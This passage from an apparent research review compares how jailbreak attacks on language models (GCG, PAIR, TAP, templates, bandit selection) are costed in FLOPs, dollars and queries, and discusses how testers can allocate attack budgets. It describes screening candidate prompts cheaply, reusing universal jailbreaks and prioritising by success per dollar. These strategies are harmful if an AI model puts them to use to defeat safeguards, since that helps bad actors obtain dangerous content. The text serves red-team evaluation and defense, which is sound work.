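Attackers can reduce their exposure by searching on a surrogate, as Jailbreak-Zero does, but this doesn't always work well. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG prompts on a very small model and sent them to Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of goals, after which further steps didn't help. Exposure and effort need separate counts because someone who runs the optimisation on a private copy of the weights exposes none of GCG's queries to a monitor.

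### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. They use a standard approximation in which a model with P parameters needs about 2 × P × L operations to process L tokens. For each try, they add up the computation used by the target, the judge and any attacker model, plus the extra that GCG requires. They then find the average computation per goal at which an attack has broken half the goals.

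They compared GCG and PAIR with an attack that picks one of eight fixed templates at random for every try. This is repeated sampling rather than a single pass of broad scanning. Each attack had up to 10 queries per goal. The table shows the three models on which PAIR succeeded on more HarmBench goals than the template attack did. Computation is in TFLOPs, or trillions of floating-point operations.

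| Target | ASR per goal: templates | PAIR | GCG | TFLOPs to break half: templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO version) | 67% | 75% | 52% | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 97% | 73% | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 98% | 36% | 21 | 31 | Never reached |

PAIR succeeds more often than the templates within 10 queries on all three models. But the templates need less computation to reach half the goals, both on those models and on the other six where the researchers compared the attacks directly. Stopping at half the goals captures little of PAIR's advantage, which is on the harder ones. A 90% threshold would favor PAIR on Qwen3 4B, because PAIR passed 90% there and the templates never did.

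The totals are doubtful. Under the formula and input lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, one verdict from their judge would take 29 to 35 TFLOPs. In several cases, that is more than the total compute they report for the templates. If judging took that much compute, the templates' relative advantage over PAIR would shrink, because both attacks need a verdict on each try.

They also found that, on one model, the computation needed to break half the goals varied about fivefold between types of harm, so giving each type the same budget doesn't test them all equally thoroughly. Increasing the size of the target from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computation needed by 20 for GCG but by only 2.8 for the templates. A developer who tested with GCG alone would have greatly overestimated how much protection size gives.

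Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measure the compute used by optimisation, self-refinement, sampling and genetic search attacks in FLOPs. Their saturating curve shows separately the level at which an attack stops improving and how quickly it gets there, whereas a single success rate combines the two.

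Suppose one attack's success rate levels off at 60% and gets halfway there in 10 units of computation, while another's levels off at 90% and needs 40 units to get halfway. After 10 units, the first attack leads by 30% to 14%. After 100 units, the second leads by 74% to 60%. Which attack is better depends on the budget, even though the computation for both is measured in the same unit.

Measuring computation also leaves out work that others have already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the computation of every model involved in an attack, but notes that a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would still register as zero FLOPs. This omission favors broad scanning most, since its library may contain years of other people's trial and error. The low FLOP count is accurate for an attacker who can download the library, but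 misleading as an estimate of how hard the jailbreaks were to find.

### A price in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among 500 expert-guided prompts | Cost by random search |
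|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker should expect to spend. If 3 in 1,000 random prompts were universal jailbreaks, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only 5% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. Timm and colleagues calculate the bound from that limit. They give the same bound for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing. The bound therefore reflects how long they searched, and can't be used to tell which of the robust models is stronger. It also applies only to their method, because an iterative search might find a jailbreak for less.

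Even a price in dollars depends on its definition. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, but the full report also gives a figure of $206. The lower figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one is the estimated cost to an attacker who wants a single jailbreak, and it allows for near-duplicates and for the queries needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable.

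Both figures exclude wages and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The missing wages matter because expertise helped so much. Of the expert-guided prompts, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, measures effort in experts' time instead. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Seven hours of a specialist's work could easily cost more than the $278 of queries that broke Gemini 3.1 Pro.

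### What a bigger query budget buys

In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested an iterative attack that runs six searches side by side and uses detailed ratings of each reply to choose the next revision. Raising the budget from 10 to 40 queries increased its average success rate on 100 goals only from 84.4% to 86.8% across five small open-weight models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, the same increase raised success from 19% to 31%.

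Diminishing returns are normal when goals differ in difficulty, but false alarms probably also contributed by ending some searches early. A search stops when a reply's rating passes a threshold. In longer searches, raising that threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased success on the open models from 87.8% to 90.6% and average queries per goal from 8.9 to 13.0. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries but did not increase success any further.

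A better attacker model may help more than extra queries. With 10 queries per goal on Qwen2.5 7B, TAP succeeded on 76% of goals and PAIR on 57% when Mixtral-8x7B wrote the prompts. With Vicuna-13B as the attacker, TAP fell to 32% and PAIR to 37%. The number of target queries was the same throughout, so a budget counted only in those queries would leave out the choice of attacker model, which mattered most here.

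### Exploring first, then spending where it pays

A tester can spend a small part of the budget on a broad pass to find which prompts work or which subjects are weak, then spend the rest on those.

Suppose a tester has ten prompts, 1,000 goals and one query for each goal. Nine of the prompts work on 2% of goals and one works on 20%, but the tester doesn't know which. Dividing the goals equally among the prompts succeeds on about 38 goals. The tester could instead try each prompt on a different set of 20 goals, then use the most successful one on the remaining 800. This picks the best prompt about 90% of the time and succeeds on an average of about 154 of the 1,000 goals.

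Timm and colleagues do something similar when they estimate costs. Their simulated attacker tries each candidate prompt on eight goals and drops it unless it works on at least four. A prompt that works on 75% of goals passes this screen 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes 6% of the time. Only prompts that pass get a full test of about 100 goals. For a typical domain, screening cut the estimated cost from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5 and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screens of one, three or five goals were cheaper still. With a screen of 30 goals, the estimated cost was two to two and a half times as high as with eight, because the attacker spent too much on testing bad prompts.

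Their results also support using a low-budget pass of random prompts to locate weaknesses. Across the two vulnerable models and five domains, the weak spots ranked almost identically under random and expert-guided prompts (a rank correlation of 0.93). The expert exploited each weakness far more fully but found few new ones.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of jailbreak with bandit algorithms, which try one jailbreak per goal and shift towards those that have worked. This takes about 9,000 queries for the paper's 9,036 training goals, while testing each of 70 known jailbreaks on every goal would take about 630,000. On 1,239 new goals and 15 open-weight models, the best algorithm's success rate per attempt was 37 percentage points higher than with random choice.

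Most of the algorithms did much worse without the exploration phase. This is unsurprising, since 1,239 goals allow only about 18 tries for each of 70 jailbreaks, and every try used for learning also counts toward the final score.

A simpler method might do nearly as well as the bandit. With the same 9,000 queries, a tester could try every jailbreak on 129 goals and keep the one that succeeds most often. If the goals are drawn at random, the margin of error on each success rate is at most 9 points, which is usually small enough to pick a jailbreak close to the best. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of goals could mislead the tester. In an order they selected to make the simple method fail, the chosen jailbreak succeeded on 5.1% of new goals, while the bandit's choices succeeded on 67.2%.

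### Reusing a success on other goals

Exploration is useful only if what works on one goal also works on others. Shukla and colleagues tested this by leaving out one of six subject areas during exploration and then attacking only that area. Average success changed by at most about 6 points. Lessons also carried over between related models. Attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model had 87% success after exploration on a smaller version and 89% after exploration on the model itself. In a small trial, lessons from an open-weight Llama model gave only 21% success on Grok, a closed model.

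Reuse changes the comparison between scanning and probing because a tester has to find a reusable jailbreak only once but has to run a separate search for every goal without one. Suppose finding a reusable jailbreak takes 5,000 queries, after which it needs one query per goal. If a separate search takes 50 queries per goal and succeeds equally often, the reusable jailbreak uses fewer queries in total after about 100 goals. For a tester with five goals, separate searches take only 250 queries, so finding a reusable jailbreak isn't worthwhile.

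The two strategies can also be combined, since an iterative search on a few goals may produce a prompt that the tester can then try on hundreds more. A high success rate in that scan shows that the prompt works for many goals, but the successes may all come from one weakness. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their cost estimates by treating jailbreaks that share many components as partial duplicates.

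### Success against breadth

Jailbreak-Zero's second set of experiments measures the trade-off between exploiting a weakness and looking for others. Hu and colleagues gave the attacker 14 written policies describing types of harm, such as violent crime, instead of a list of goals, then trained it on its own successful prompts. Removing near-duplicates from the training data made the attacker rely less on the approaches it used most.

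| Training data | Success per prompt | Distinct topics among successes | Policies with more than 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates left in | 56.2% | 182 | 13 of 14 |
| Some removed | 54.9% | 216 | 13 of 14 |
| More removed | 52.5% | 346 | 12 of 14 |

The number of topics is an average per policy, from samples of up to 1,000 successful prompts. This number almost doubled in exchange for a 3.7-point drop in the success rate. Hu and colleagues call it "diversity" and use "coverage" for the last column, which tends to rise with the success rate. An attacker can therefore score well on the coverage measure while asking about the same few topics within each policy.

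The trade-off was worse without training. Telling the attacker to avoid the topic of an earlier success increased the number of topics by 15%, from 196 to 225, but cut the success rate from 21.1% to 16.3%. The topic counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to count as one topic. Hu and colleagues varied that threshold, and the attacker trained for breadth found more topics at every setting they tried.

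### Which division suits which tester

A tester comparing models should keep the division of the budget fixed. If the budget moves towards whatever works, each model gets a different mix of prompts and subjects, and their average success rates are no longer comparable. A pilot can still help to choose prompts, provided the tester finalizes the list before the comparison and gives every model the same number of tries. To estimate how well the models resist a persistent attacker, the tester should add tries on each goal before adding more goals.

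For a developer looking for faults to fix, it makes more sense to explore first and limit the number of queries used on any one fault. Once a prompt has broken ten goals in a subject, an eleventh success adds little. The remaining queries are better used on other subjects and other kinds of prompts, even if the success rate falls. The developer also has to explore again after each fix. Hu and colleagues twice retrained a model to refuse the attacks they had found, and retrained their attacker each time. The attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%.

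A few goals may be so dangerous that a single success would be a disaster. Most of the budget should then go to searching deeply on those goals, with a capable attacker model, several independent searches and a strict rule for when to stop. Exploration is still useful on related but less critical goals, since a jailbreak that works there gives the deeper searches a better starting point. The total number of goals broken is a poor measure here, because the tester needs to know whether the model resists attacks on these particular goals and, if it doesn't, how much effort it took to break them.

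To estimate what an attack would require of a real criminal, a tester should measure what matters to the criminal, including money, time and the risk of a ban. The tester should reuse jailbreaks, use inexpensive screening and start from public prompts, because an attacker would.

If one working jailbreak is enough, the tester can stop at the first success and should begin with the methods with the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose a public prompt costs $1 to try and works 10% of the time, while an iterative search costs $50 and works 60% of the time. Trying the public prompt first costs $46 on average, and trying the search first costs $50.40. The chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in either order if the two methods succeed independently.
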